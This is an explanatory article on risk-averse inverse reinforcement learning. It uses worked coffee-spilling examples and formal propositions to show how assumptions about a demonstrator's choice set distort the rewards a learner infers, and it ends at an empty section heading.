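# Risk-averse inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what people want from flawed demonstrations

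## How does a machine infer a goal from behaviour, and why does it copy mistakes?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which is a rule for scoring behaviour, and searches for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse problem, a computer receives a record of behaviour, such as a person parking a car or steering a robot arm, and looks for a reward function under which those actions would have been sensible. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng first treated it formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

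Engineers adopted inverse reinforcement learning because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Plenty of people can drive, but few could say how much delay they would accept for a given extra distance from the car in front. A reward function is also more adaptable than a recording of behaviour. As Ramachandran and Amir pointed out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), a machine that has the reward function can work out new behaviour when its surroundings change. Russell has also championed the approach as a way for AI systems to learn human values, a use that Steinhardt and Evans examined in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

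In all of these uses, people often fail to do what they mean to do. A learner that assumes the person could have done anything cannot recognise a failure, so it treats the spilled coffee as the goal. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) proposed that a robot should compare a demonstration only with similar or simpler behaviour, and they described the resulting inference as risk-averse. Their proposal changes the denominator of a fraction in the standard calculation.

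### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The raw material is the trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as one complete attempt at carrying a cup across a kitchen. Most methods describe a trajectory by a short list of measured features (the share of the coffee that ends up on the floor, say, and the number of seconds the trip takes) and score it by a weighted sum:

$$r_\theta(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

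Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\Phi(\xi)$ its list of features and $\theta$ the list of weights. A negative weight on spilled coffee means the person dislikes spilling it. Abbeel and Ng used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), with driving as their example. The learner is given the features and has to infer only the weights, which makes the problem manageable, but it can't detect a concern that no feature measures.

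Even so, behaviour alone never determines the weights. If every weight is zero, all trajectories are equally good, so the all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) mention this degenerate solution in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doubling every weight also doesn't change which trajectory is best. In a less trivial example from Ramachandran and Amir, an expert repeatedly picks an action that returns to the current state with probability 0.4 and leads to either of two other states with probability 0.3 each. The choice looks the same whichever of the three states the expert values.

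How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitation from learning what someone actually prefers. In imitation, a wrong reward does no harm as long as it helps the machine behave like the demonstrator. When the aim is to learn preferences, a wrong reward is a wrong answer. Abbeel and Ng's aim was imitation. Their algorithm may never find the expert's reward, but it still performs nearly as well as the expert. That is enough when the expert drives well, but if a demonstrator spills most of the coffee, the machine will too.

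### Turning a choice into evidence

Ramachandran and Amir's learner assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one, and revises those probabilities as demonstrations come in. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. To calculate them, the learner needs a likelihood, which is the probability of a demonstration if the person had a given reward.

The usual answer is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant, beta:

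$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \hat{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in \hat{C}} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi'))}$$

Beta is the rationality parameter. At zero, the person chooses at random, and as beta grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the formula as describing a person whose results are, on average, within some margin of the best and whose choices are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin gives a lower beta. At infinite beta, the formula becomes a set of inequalities requiring the demonstrated trajectory to score at least as well as every alternative.

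Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior after a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations, on the assumption that each one is an independent choice:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, \hat{C}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} P(\xi \mid \theta, \hat{C})$$

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner that assumes people act optimally tolerates no error in its model of the person, while one that uses the Boltzmann formula tolerates many kinds. It does not tolerate every kind, and the kind that matters here enters through $\hat{C}$.

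Nearly all the evidence in a demonstration comes from comparing it with what the person could have done instead. The numerator of the likelihood depends on how well the demonstration scores under a given reward, and the denominator adds up the corresponding terms for every trajectory the learner assumes the person could have produced. If one of those trajectories scores far better under that reward than what the person did, the reward becomes less probable, because a person who wanted it would probably have chosen the better trajectory.

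The choice of which alternatives to compare affects the probabilities even when nobody makes a mistake. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes from A to B. Dividing the probability among whole routes gives each a third. Dividing it among the driver's options at each junction, as in Ramachandran and Amir's version of the likelihood, gives one route half and the other two a quarter each. The roads and rewards are the same in both calculations.

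A person's choice set is the set of trajectories they could actually have demonstrated. The learner does not observe this set, so it works with an estimate, $\hat{C}$, called the assumed choice set. For some kinds of feedback the estimate is easy. When a person compares two trajectories on a screen, Jeon and colleagues note, the options are those two. When a person switches a robot off, the alternative was to leave it on. For demonstrations, the convention is to include every possible trajectory, but Jeon and colleagues warn that a set nobody observes may be wrong and may spoil the inference. Jonnavittula and Losey make the objection more specific. The conventional set contains every trajectory that the robot's mechanics allow, even those that the person holding the joystick could not produce.

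### Four sources of mistakes

A demonstration can fall short of what the person wanted for different reasons. These reasons need separate names because they appear in different parts of the formula.

A *limitation* is an inability to do better. In Jonnavittula and Losey's running example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and wants to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints but the joystick has few directions, so the best the person can do is avoid turning the cup completely over.

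An *oversight* is a failure to notice a better option farther away. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, and misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts elsewhere in the shop. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

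A *slip* is a random error, such as a thumb that pushes the joystick up when its owner meant right.

A *false belief* is a misunderstanding of the situation. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they just wanted to go for a walk.

Of these mistakes, beta accounts only for slips. It allows for errors, but treats serious ones as rarer than minor ones and the best available option as the most likely choice. A limitation breaks that pattern because it affects every attempt in the same way, so the person never achieves the best option on the learner's list. Limitations and oversights are errors in the assumed choice set. The shopper could physically have reached the cheaper packet, but Freedman and colleagues leave it out of the choice set because the shopper never considered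 it. Neither beta nor a corrected choice set accounts for false beliefs. The walker could have stayed at home and chose reasonably given what they believed, so the learner would have to score the walk by the outcome the walker expected.

Observing an action does not show whether it came from a false belief, a slip or a genuine preference. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a person who takes an ineffective drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects.

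### The coffee example in numbers

In Jonnavittula and Losey's version of the coffee example, the user cannot avoid spilling at least 75% of the cup, and the robot weighs two opposite rewards, one for keeping the coffee in and one for pouring it out. The five-option version below and its arithmetic are our own.

Suppose that a trip can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. The user can manage only 75 or 100%, wants no spill, and shows 75%. The robot gives equal prior probability to "avoid spilling", whose reward is minus the share spilled, and "spill", whose reward is plus the share spilled. Beta is 5. The robot assumes that all five outcomes were open to the user, and the Boltzmann formula then gives these probabilities:

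| Coffee spilled | If the user wants to avoid spilling | If the user wants to spill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 20.5% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 75% | 1.7% | 20.5% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 71.5% |

The user showed 75%. Under "avoid spilling", that had a probability of only 1.7%, because the robot wrongly assumed that the user could have chosen three better outcomes, which took nearly all the probability. Under "spill", it had a probability of 20.5%. With equal priors, the probability of "avoid spilling" is therefore 1.7 / (1.7 + 20.5), or about 8%. The user did their best to avoid spilling the coffee, but the robot is now about 92% sure that they wanted to spill it.

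More demonstrations make the error worse. Each 75% spill multiplies the odds in favour of "spill" by $e^{2.5}$, about 12, so the probability of "avoid spilling" falls to 0.7% after two demonstrations and about 0.06% after three. The multiplication would be sound if the five-option list were right, since each trip would then be a new chance for the user to do better. But the same lack of skill caused all three spills, and the robot treats them as three separate decisions.

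Treating the user as clumsier, by lowering beta, doesn't help either, because it only slows the robot's progress towards the wrong answer. For these five outcomes, a single 75% spill multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong goal by $e^{\beta/2}$, which is above one for every positive beta. With beta at 1, the first demonstration leaves "avoid spilling" with a probability of 38% instead of 7.6%, but fifteen demonstrations bring it down to the same 0.06%.

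### Why the learner reproduces the average

The two-reward robot could only choose between opposite rewards. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, developed by Ziebart and colleagues, lets the reward weights take any value and shows in what sense a standard learner copies the behaviour it observes.

They began from the ambiguity described above. Many different distributions over trajectories reproduce a demonstrator's average features. Out of all these they chose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, on the ground that it expresses no preference beyond what the averages require. In symbols, the problem is to maximise $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$ subject to

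$$\sum_{\xi} P(\xi)\,\Phi(\xi) = \tilde{\Phi}$$

where $\tilde{\Phi}$ is the average of the features over the demonstrations and the probabilities add up to one. Attach a multiplier to each feature's constraint, set the derivative with respect to each $P(\xi)$ to zero, and the solution has the form

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi'))$$

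The multipliers are the reward weights. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with beta absorbed into $\theta$ because the data determine only the product of the two.

One can reach the same condition from the side of the data. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is $\theta \cdot \tilde{\Phi} - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average of the features under the learner's own distribution, so the gradient is

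$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{\Phi} - \sum_\xi P(\xi \mid \theta)\,\Phi(\xi)$$

At the best-fitting weights, the gradient is zero and the two averages agree. The match is exact when actions have predictable results; for random environments, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation. They guarantee that if the person's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, the learner earns on average exactly what the demonstrator earned, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore cannot do better than the demonstrator on average.

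In the coffee example, the only feature is the share spilled, and the demonstrated average is 0.75. Writing $x = e^{\theta/4}$, the matching condition over the five outcomes becomes $x^4 = x^2 + 2x + 3$, which gives $x \approx 1.76$ and $\theta \approx 2.3$. The weight on spilling is positive because a learner with zero weight would pick among the five outcomes at random and spill 50% on average, so it needs a positive weight to reach 75%. Whether the learner infers from 75% that the demonstrator wants to spill or to avoid spilling depends on the average of the assumed options, so assuming a different choice set can change the conclusion.

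In one respect, the learned behaviour is worse than a copy of the user's. The fitted distribution has an average loss of 75% of the cup, but it includes losing the whole cup on 46% of trips and nothing on 5%. A robot that maximised the learned reward instead of sampling from this distribution would empty the cup every time, even though the user never emptied it once.

The method is still useful for predicting behaviour, which is what it was built to do. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a map of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, its predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. They also wanted to use what the model learned to recommend routes, but if the drivers overlooked a good road, a model that predicts them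 accurately would fail to recommend that road to a newcomer.

In that study, Ziebart and colleagues compared each trip with a class of reasonably good paths rather than all possible paths, to save computing time and avoid routes that go in circles. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore used a restricted set of alternatives from the start, although this set kept the strong competitors to each trip.

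*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces how the approach was extended from small grid worlds to simulated robots with continuous movements. It is still a standard baseline for work on flawed demonstrators. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) compares against a maximum entropy learner with a separate beta for each demonstrator, set from that demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality. Separate betas let the learner give less weight to a clumsy person's choices, but, as the coffee arithmetic shows, they don't identify what that person was unable to do.

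### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

Reproducing the flaws in demonstrations is a different failure from overfitting, and the usual remedies for overfitting don't fix it. A model overfits when it has so much freedom that it fits the accidents of a small sample. Its poor predictions on new data reveal the problem, and statisticians respond by collecting more data or penalising large weights. Ziebart and colleagues account for overfitting, noting that the error in the measured averages shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, with a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and that allowing for the remaining error amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights.

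The coffee learner has one weight and five outcomes, so it has little room to overfit. Its data aren't a fluke either. The next demonstration will spill 75% again, as the model's average predicts, so a test on held-back trips would not reveal a problem. A penalty would shrink the weight of 2.3 towards zero but could not make it negative, and there is less reason to use one as the number of demonstrations grows. The error is in the assumption about what the user could have done, which more behaviour from the same user cannot test.

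Steinhardt and Evans simulated a related failure. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and each day she either works or waits. She cares about the task but, like many people, leaves it to the last day. The learning algorithm assumes that she acts optimally apart from some random noise, and it estimates the noise level from her behaviour. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes on day nine, its estimate of how much she values the task returns to roughly where it began, because the only explanation left is that she acts more or less at random. The algorithm cannot infer that she cares about the task but procrastinates, because its model does not include procrastination.

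A learner scored on how well it predicts actions can even settle on the wrong explanation for them. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the learner may conclude that the person enjoys boring work. Steinhardt and Evans observe that this explanation is right 99% of the time, and that a slightly faulty version of the true explanation may well do worse.

Skalse and Abate assume that no model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, and ask how much error in the model is tolerable when inferring a reward. They cite somewhat reassuring experiments from 2021 by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of people can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. A learner may therefore not need a perfect account of what the coffee carrier can do, but it does need a better one than the assumption that the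 carrier can do anything.

### Three meanings of "risk-averse"

The word can describe the person, the machine's actions or the machine's inference, and the literature uses it for each.

People dislike risk, so someone may carry a cup the long way round a table to avoid a small chance of dropping it. Skalse and Abate note that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a risk-neutral person, who weighs each outcome strictly by its probability, and that other researchers have built learners for people with various attitudes to risk. A learner that assumes risk neutrality can explain the detour only by exaggerating how much the person minds a broken cup. Caution is part of what the person wants, so the detour is not a mistake.

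A machine can also act cautiously. If a robot has not established whether its user minds spills, it can choose a movement that would be tolerable either way. This caution is part of planning, which comes after inference.

Jonnavittula and Losey use the word for the inference itself, and they define it by entropy, here the entropy of the posterior:

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, \hat{C}) \log P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, \hat{C})$$

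High entropy means that the learner remains unsure. In the coffee example, entropy starts at 1 bit, for two equally likely rewards, falls to 0.39 bits after one demonstration and is below 0.01 after three. Entropy should fall as the machine learns, so Jonnavittula and Losey compare the learner's entropy with that of an ideal learner that sees the same demonstrations and knows the person's true choice set. Inference that ends with more entropy than the ideal learner's is risk-averse, and inference that ends with less is risk-seeking. This definition covers only confidence, not whether the favoured reward is right or what the machine does next. In their user study, the robot averaged the weights in its posterior and followed whatever trajectory scored best under that average, so it was cautious only in its inference.

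## What follows from assuming that the person could do little else?

In the coffee example, the robot became 92% sure that the user wanted to spill because it assumed three outcomes that the user could not produce. Removing those three outcomes reverses the conclusion. If the robot assumes that the user could only spill 75% or 100%, a user who wants to avoid spilling spills 75% with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.25})$, about 78%, and a user who wants to spill spills 75% with probability 22%. With equal priors, the robot is therefore 78% sure after one demonstration that the user wants to avoid spilling. If the robot assumes that the user could only spill 75%, the demonstration is certain under either reward, and the probability of each reward stays at 50% however often the user repeats it.

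| Outcomes the robot assumes | "Avoid spilling" after one demonstration | After three | Entropy after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 8% | 0.06% | 0.39 bits |
| 25, 50, 75, 100% | 22% | 2% | 0.77 bits |
| 50, 75, 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 75, 100% (the true choice set) | 78% | 98% | 0.77 bits |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |

Each better outcome that the robot wrongly adds to the true choice set divides the odds of "avoid spilling" by about 3.5. The robot is undecided after adding one such outcome and wrong after adding two.

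Jonnavittula and Losey assume that a robot will always get the choice set wrong to some degree, because users' abilities differ so much. They then ask whether it is better for the robot to overestimate the choice set, meaning that its assumed set contains the true one, or to underestimate it, meaning that the true set contains the assumed one. They answer with four propositions, three about these errors and one about whether the robot could avoid them by waiting.

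### Perfect rationality turns inference into elimination

The first three propositions rest on three assumptions. First, the person is perfectly rational (beta is infinite), so they always show the best trajectory in their choice set. Second, the assumed choice set includes the demonstration. The robot can easily ensure this because it sees the demonstration first and can add it to the set. Third, no two trajectories earn the same reward, so there is always a single best one.

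Under these assumptions, the likelihood of a demonstration is either one or zero. It is one if the demonstration is the best trajectory in the assumed set under the reward in question, and zero if anything else in the set is better. Write $S(\hat{C})$ for the rewards under which the demonstration $\xi$ is the best trajectory in $\hat{C}$. The posterior keeps these rewards, discards the others and rescales what remains:

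$$P(\theta \mid \xi, \hat{C}) = \frac{P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in S(\hat{C})} P(\theta')} \quad \text{if } \theta \in S(\hat{C}), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This would not hold if two trajectories were equally good, because the person might show either and the likelihood would be a half. The assumption therefore excludes the all-zero reward, under which all trajectories are equally good.

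Repeating a demonstration also no longer changes the inference. A perfectly rational person in an unchanged situation takes the same trajectory every time, so each repeat multiplies the likelihood by one. The false certainty built up over three coffee trips because a finite beta treats each trip as an independent draw.

All three proofs use the same fact about $S(\hat{C})$. A trajectory that is optimal in a large set is also optimal in any smaller set that includes it. Removing other options can therefore enlarge the set of rewards that the demonstration maximises, but never shrink it.

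### Proposition 1: confidence

*Overestimating the choice set is risk-seeking and underestimating it is risk-averse.* Both terms refer to entropy, as before.

Suppose the ideal learner, which knows the true choice set $C$, has narrowed the candidate rewards down to $S(C)$. A learner that overestimates the choice set compares the demonstration with everything in $C$ and more, so it keeps the same rewards or fewer. One that underestimates it compares the demonstration with only part of $C$, so it keeps all of $S(C)$ and possibly more. If all the candidates started out equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of the number that remain, so overestimating gives at most the ideal learner's entropy and underestimating gives at least that much.

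The proof in Jonnavittula and Losey's paper ends with the number of rewards over which the belief is spread and doesn't mention the prior. Getting from that number to entropy requires equal prior probabilities, as a small counterexample of our own shows. Suppose three candidate rewards have prior probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the true choice set rules out none of them. The ideal learner keeps its prior, which has an entropy of 0.57 bits. A second learner assumes extra options that rule out the first reward. It is left with two equally likely candidates and an entropy of 1 bit, so overestimating the choice set has made it less confident than the ideal learner.

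Underestimating the choice set can also make a learner count as risk-seeking under the entropy definition, even though it has only kept its prior. This happens when the true choice set rules out the reward that was most likely under the prior, but the smaller assumed set does not. The learner then still assigns 90% probability to a reward that the ideal learner has ruled out.

### Propositions 2 and 3: the worst cases

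*In the worst case, a learner that overestimates what the person can do becomes certain of a wrong reward.* If the assumed set contains a better trajectory than the best one the person can manage, the true reward gets a likelihood of zero. If the demonstration is the best trajectory in the assumed set under exactly one other candidate, that candidate gets all the probability. For example, suppose the cup's shape makes it impossible to spill more than 75%, this user always spills 75%, and the robot assumes the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50 or 75%. A user who wanted to avoid spilling would have shown 0% and one who wanted to spill would have shown 75%, so the robot is certain that the user wanted to spill. No later demonstration can correct this, because a reward whose probability reaches zero stays at zero.

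*In the worst case, a learner that underestimates the person's options learns nothing.* If it assumes that the demonstration was the only option, then the demonstration is the best option under every reward, so every likelihood is one and the posterior equals the prior. Economists who study shoppers with unknown options have to exclude the same case. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) allows choice sets to be unobserved and to differ between people, but it assumes that every set has a known minimum size greater than one.

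Behind Proposition 3 is a guarantee that holds for any underestimate, including the most extreme. The person chose the best trajectory in their choice set, so nothing in a subset of it can be better. The true reward $\theta^*$ always survives, and its probability lies between two limits:

$$P(\theta^*) \;\le\; P(\theta^* \mid \xi, \hat{C}) \;\le\; P(\theta^* \mid \xi, C) \qquad \text{when } \hat{C} \subseteq C$$

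The left-hand inequality means that an underestimating learner never ends up with less belief in the truth than it started with. It holds because discarding some candidates can only raise the probability of those that remain. The right-hand inequality holds because the ideal learner discards at least as many candidates. Unlike Proposition 1, this result doesn't depend on equal priors.

The guarantee also requires less than its wording suggests, because the assumed set may include trajectories that the person could never produce, as long as none of them beats the demonstration under the true reward. For example, if someone using a joystick to carry coffee wanted to avoid spills, it does no harm to assume that they could have thrown the cup across the room, even if the joystick makes throwing impossible. Only adding trajectories that beat the demonstration is harmful, but a learner can't reliably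 identify those without the true reward.

Overestimating the person's options is more of a gamble. If the extra options include something better than the demonstration, the probability of the true reward drops to zero. If they don't, the learner gives the true reward at least as much probability as the ideal learner does. A skilled user's demonstration would lead to the second result. Suppose that someone can spill only 0 or 25% and shows 0%. Under the earlier Boltzmann calculation with beta at 5, a robot using this choice set gives "avoid spilling" a probability of 78%, while one that assumes all five outcomes gives it 99%. Such possible gains are one reason Freedman and colleagues advise erring towards a large set. Propositions 2 and 3 compare only the worst cases, not how often each occurs.

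Jonnavittula and Losey illustrate the propositions with the coffee example, in which the robot becomes confident that the user wants to spill, but the example doesn't quite fit the proofs. A perfectly rational user who wanted to spill would have emptied the cup, and one who wanted to avoid spilling, with all five outcomes available, would have spilled nothing. A 75% spill is therefore impossible under both rewards, and the elimination formula divides zero by zero. The example works if beta is large but finite. As beta grows, the robot approaches certainty that the user wanted to spill, because it favours the reward under which the demonstration falls least short of the best assumed option. The shortfall is 25 percentage points if the user wanted to spill and 75 if they wanted to avoid it. The robot then reaches a confident answer without the warning an impossible demonstration would have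 given it that its model is wrong.

### The direction of a preference without its strength

With only two opposite rewards, the robot had to decide which way the user's preference ran. If the weight on spilled coffee can take any value, a smaller choice set fixes the sign but leaves the size open. With the options 75 and 100%, and beta absorbed into the weight $\theta$, the likelihood of a 75% spill is

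$$P(75\% \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta/4}}$$

This probability is 78% for a weight of −5, 92% for −10 and 99.3% for −20. It keeps rising towards one as the weight becomes more negative, so no finite weight fits best. The same is true whenever some reward makes the demonstration the best option in the assumed set, because scaling up that reward makes the demonstration more probable. The feature-matching condition of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning also rules out a finite weight. It requires the learner's average spill to equal 75%, but any finite weight gives some probability to a 100% spill, so the average is always higher.

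The full set of five outcomes gave a finite weight of about 2.3, with the wrong sign. The smaller set corrects the sign but doesn't determine the size, which has to come from the prior. The size matters as soon as there is a second feature. For example, a robot that puts an enormous weight on spilled coffee and a modest one on time will cross the kitchen very slowly to save a single drop.

Perfect rationality makes this worse, because every negative weight then gives the demonstration a likelihood of exactly one. The choice shows which option the person prefers, but not by how much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly deterministic experts because its method needs some randomness in behaviour to identify the reward. It also shows that assuming the wrong level of randomness only rescales the reward. A learner that assumes half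 the true beta infers weights twice as large, with the same signs and proportions.

With a finite beta, the lower limit in the guarantee also fails. Suppose the candidates are a moderate dislike of spilling, which is the truth, and an extreme one. Even if the learner knows the choice set exactly and the user always does their best, every 75% spill is more probable under the extreme dislike. The true reward therefore loses probability with each trip, although the learner is still right that the user dislikes spilling.

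### Proposition 4: waiting for the person to show more

Instead of guessing the user's choice set, a robot might collect demonstrations until it has seen everything the user can do, and then use those demonstrations as the choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey object that the user is trying to show the task done well, so bad trajectories will rarely appear. Proposition 4 gives an upper bound on their probability, assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational rather than perfect and that the rewards in the choice set are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

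Consider the worst trajectory, with a reward of 0. Its probability on a single trip is one divided by the sum of $\exp(\beta r)$ over the choice set. This probability is highest when the sum is smallest, which happens when one trajectory has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. The sum is then $e^\beta + |C| - 1$, where $|C|$ is the number of trajectories in the set. The chance of seeing the worst trajectory at least once in $N$ independent trips is therefore at most

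$$1 - \left[\frac{|C| - 2 + e^{\beta}}{|C| - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right]^N$$

In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, the user can either tilt the mug or flip it over completely, and beta is 5. The probability of a flip is about 0.67% per demonstration, so the chance that 50 demonstrations include at least one flip is at most 29%. A 95% chance would require about 450 demonstrations.

These numbers depend on the rescaling. In the five-outcome example, the reward was minus the share spilled, so the two outcomes available to the user differ by only 0.25. A Boltzmann-rational user with the same beta of 5 would empty the cup on 22% of trips, and a robot that waited for ten trips would have a 92% chance of seeing this at least once. Waiting fails when the unseen options are much worse than the ones the person demonstrates.

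Unfortunately, the options a person rarely shows are also the most informative ones to compare with. If two options differ in reward by $\Delta$, someone who wants the better one shows the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$. Including the worse one in the assumed set multiplies the odds of the right reward over its opposite by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. For the mug, that factor is 148, and the user flips the mug about once in 149 trips. A robot that waits to see an option before including it is likely to spend a long time with a set containing only tilted mugs, from which it learns nothing, as in Proposition 3.

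### When people slip

The guarantee covers limitations. It assumes that the person did the best they could, so it doesn't cover slips.

Suppose that the user can in fact manage 50, 75 or 100%, wants to avoid spilling, and has a beta of 5. They spill 50% on 73% of trips, 75% on 21% and the whole cup on 6%. On the one trip that the robot sees, their thumb slips and they spill 75%. A robot that knows the true choice set learns nothing from this, because 75% is the middle option and equally probable under both rewards. Two robots that underestimate the set reach opposite conclusions:

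| Outcomes the robot assumes | "Avoid spilling" |
|---|---|
| 50, 75, 100% (the true choice set) | 50% |
| 75, 100% | 78% |
| 50, 75% | 22% |

Both smaller sets are subsets of the true one, so both count as underestimates. The third robot is misled because its set includes an option better than the slip but not the worse one that would have balanced it. Both underestimating robots are more confident than the ideal learner (0.77 bits of entropy against 1 bit), contrary to Proposition 1. In the opening table, a robot that adds 50% to the true set of 75% and 100% overestimates and ends up less confident than the ideal learner, which also contradicts the proposition.

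Proposition 1 can fail even when the user makes no mistake, if the learner's formula has a finite beta. Suppose the true options are 75, 80 and 100% and the user does their best. The ideal learner then gives "avoid spilling" a probability of 74%. Leaving out the 80% option raises this to 78%, because choosing 75% over 80% shows only a slight preference, while choosing it over 100% is stronger evidence. Freedman and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where the person always chose the best available demonstration and the learner used the Boltzmann formula. When the best option was in both sets, learners tended to be overconfident if their set was too small and underconfident if it was too large. Jonnavittula and Losey also dropped perfect rationality in their simulations, but there smaller sets left the learner less confident, consistent with Proposition 1. With noisy choices,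 whether a smaller set raises or lowers confidence depends on which options are missing.

Economists have studied noisy choices from unknown options for decades. Their logit model of how shoppers and commuters choose is the Boltzmann formula under another name. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, work out what happens when a researcher assumes too many options. Translated into the terms used here, their result for an assumed set that contains the true one is

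$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \hat{C}) = P(\xi \mid \theta, C) \times \pi(\theta)$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the probability that someone with reward $\theta$, offered everything in $\hat{C}$, would choose something that is really in $C$. In the original coffee example, someone who wants to avoid spilling would choose 75 or 100% only 2.2% of the time if all five outcomes were possible, while someone who wants to spill would do so 92% of the time. The extra options therefore cut the likelihood of "avoid spilling" by a factor of 46 and barely affect "spill". Overestimating hurts most when the person would have loved the options they didn't have.

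Crawford and colleagues measured the resulting bias by simulating 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. The true weight on an option's measured feature was 2. When 10% of the people were missing one option and the researcher assumed that everyone had all five, the estimated weight was too low by 0.22 on average. When 30% had only two options, it was too low by 1.14, more than half the true value.

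The survey also stated that using any subset of the true options is safe, which would have been good news for a robot that underestimates. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, pointed out that this is wrong in general. A theorem from 1978 allows estimation from a subset $D$, but only after a correction to each option's score:

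$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta r_i + \ln \pi(D \mid i)\big)}{\sum_{j \in D} \exp\big(\beta r_j + \ln \pi(D \mid j)\big)}$$

Here $\pi(D \mid j)$ is the probability that the researcher would have ended up with the subset $D$ if the person had chosen $j$. The correction cancels out only if this probability is the same for every option in $D$, a condition called uniform conditioning. A subset that the researcher fixes in advance satisfies it, and so does one made by adding a random selection of the unchosen options to the chosen one. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the point and narrowed their definition of a safe subset.

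A robot that builds its assumed set around the demonstration can easily violate this condition. Suppose a robot compares each trip only with the next worse spill, so it compares 50% with 75%, 75% with 100%, and a completely emptied cup with nothing. Every comparison favours "avoid spilling", whatever the user wants. A user with a beta of 5 who wants to spill will fall short of emptying the cup on 27% of trips. Each of those trips multiplies the odds of "avoid spilling" by 3.5, and no trip reduces them, so the robot eventually becomes certain that this user hates spills. All of this apparent evidence comes from the rule for choosing alternatives, and the correction removes it. After a 75% spill, the robot assumes the set of 75% and 100%, but it would never have built that set if the user had spilled 100%. So $\pi(D \mid 100\%)$ is zero, the 100% option drops out of the sum, and only the demonstration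 remains, which provides no evidence about what the user wants.

This problem affects Jonnavittula and Losey's method less than it affects the imaginary robot, because their method pools all the demonstrations and their alternatives into one set. Once the user has shown 50, 75 and 100%, every comparison includes all three. With only a few demonstrations, though, the pooled set still depends heavily on the rule that generates the alternatives.

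It is less clear how much a violation matters in practice. In Crawford and colleagues' simulations, the faulty subsets performed no worse than a correct one. Their estimates for chocolate bars also led to much the same conclusions after the correction, but depended strongly on the assumed options. The average weight on price was −1.74 when the researchers assumed that each shopper considered the complete range, and −0.78 when they assumed that each shopper considered only bars they had bought before.

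Using past purchases in this way is the economists' version of waiting for the person to reveal their choice set. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proves that this method gives the right weights in the long run, even if the researcher never learns the full set. The choices must follow the logit model, each person's choice probabilities must stay constant, and both the number of people and the number of past choices per person must grow. In his simulations, five or more past choices seemed to be enough, though he has no proof for a fixed number, and the method failed when the options' features changed between choices. A robot with one new user is far from meeting these conditions. It can't pool the user's data with data from other users who may want different things, no two joystick trajectories are exactly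 alike, and the user's choice probabilities change as they get better with the joystick.

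## How are the alternatives generated, and did the method work with people?

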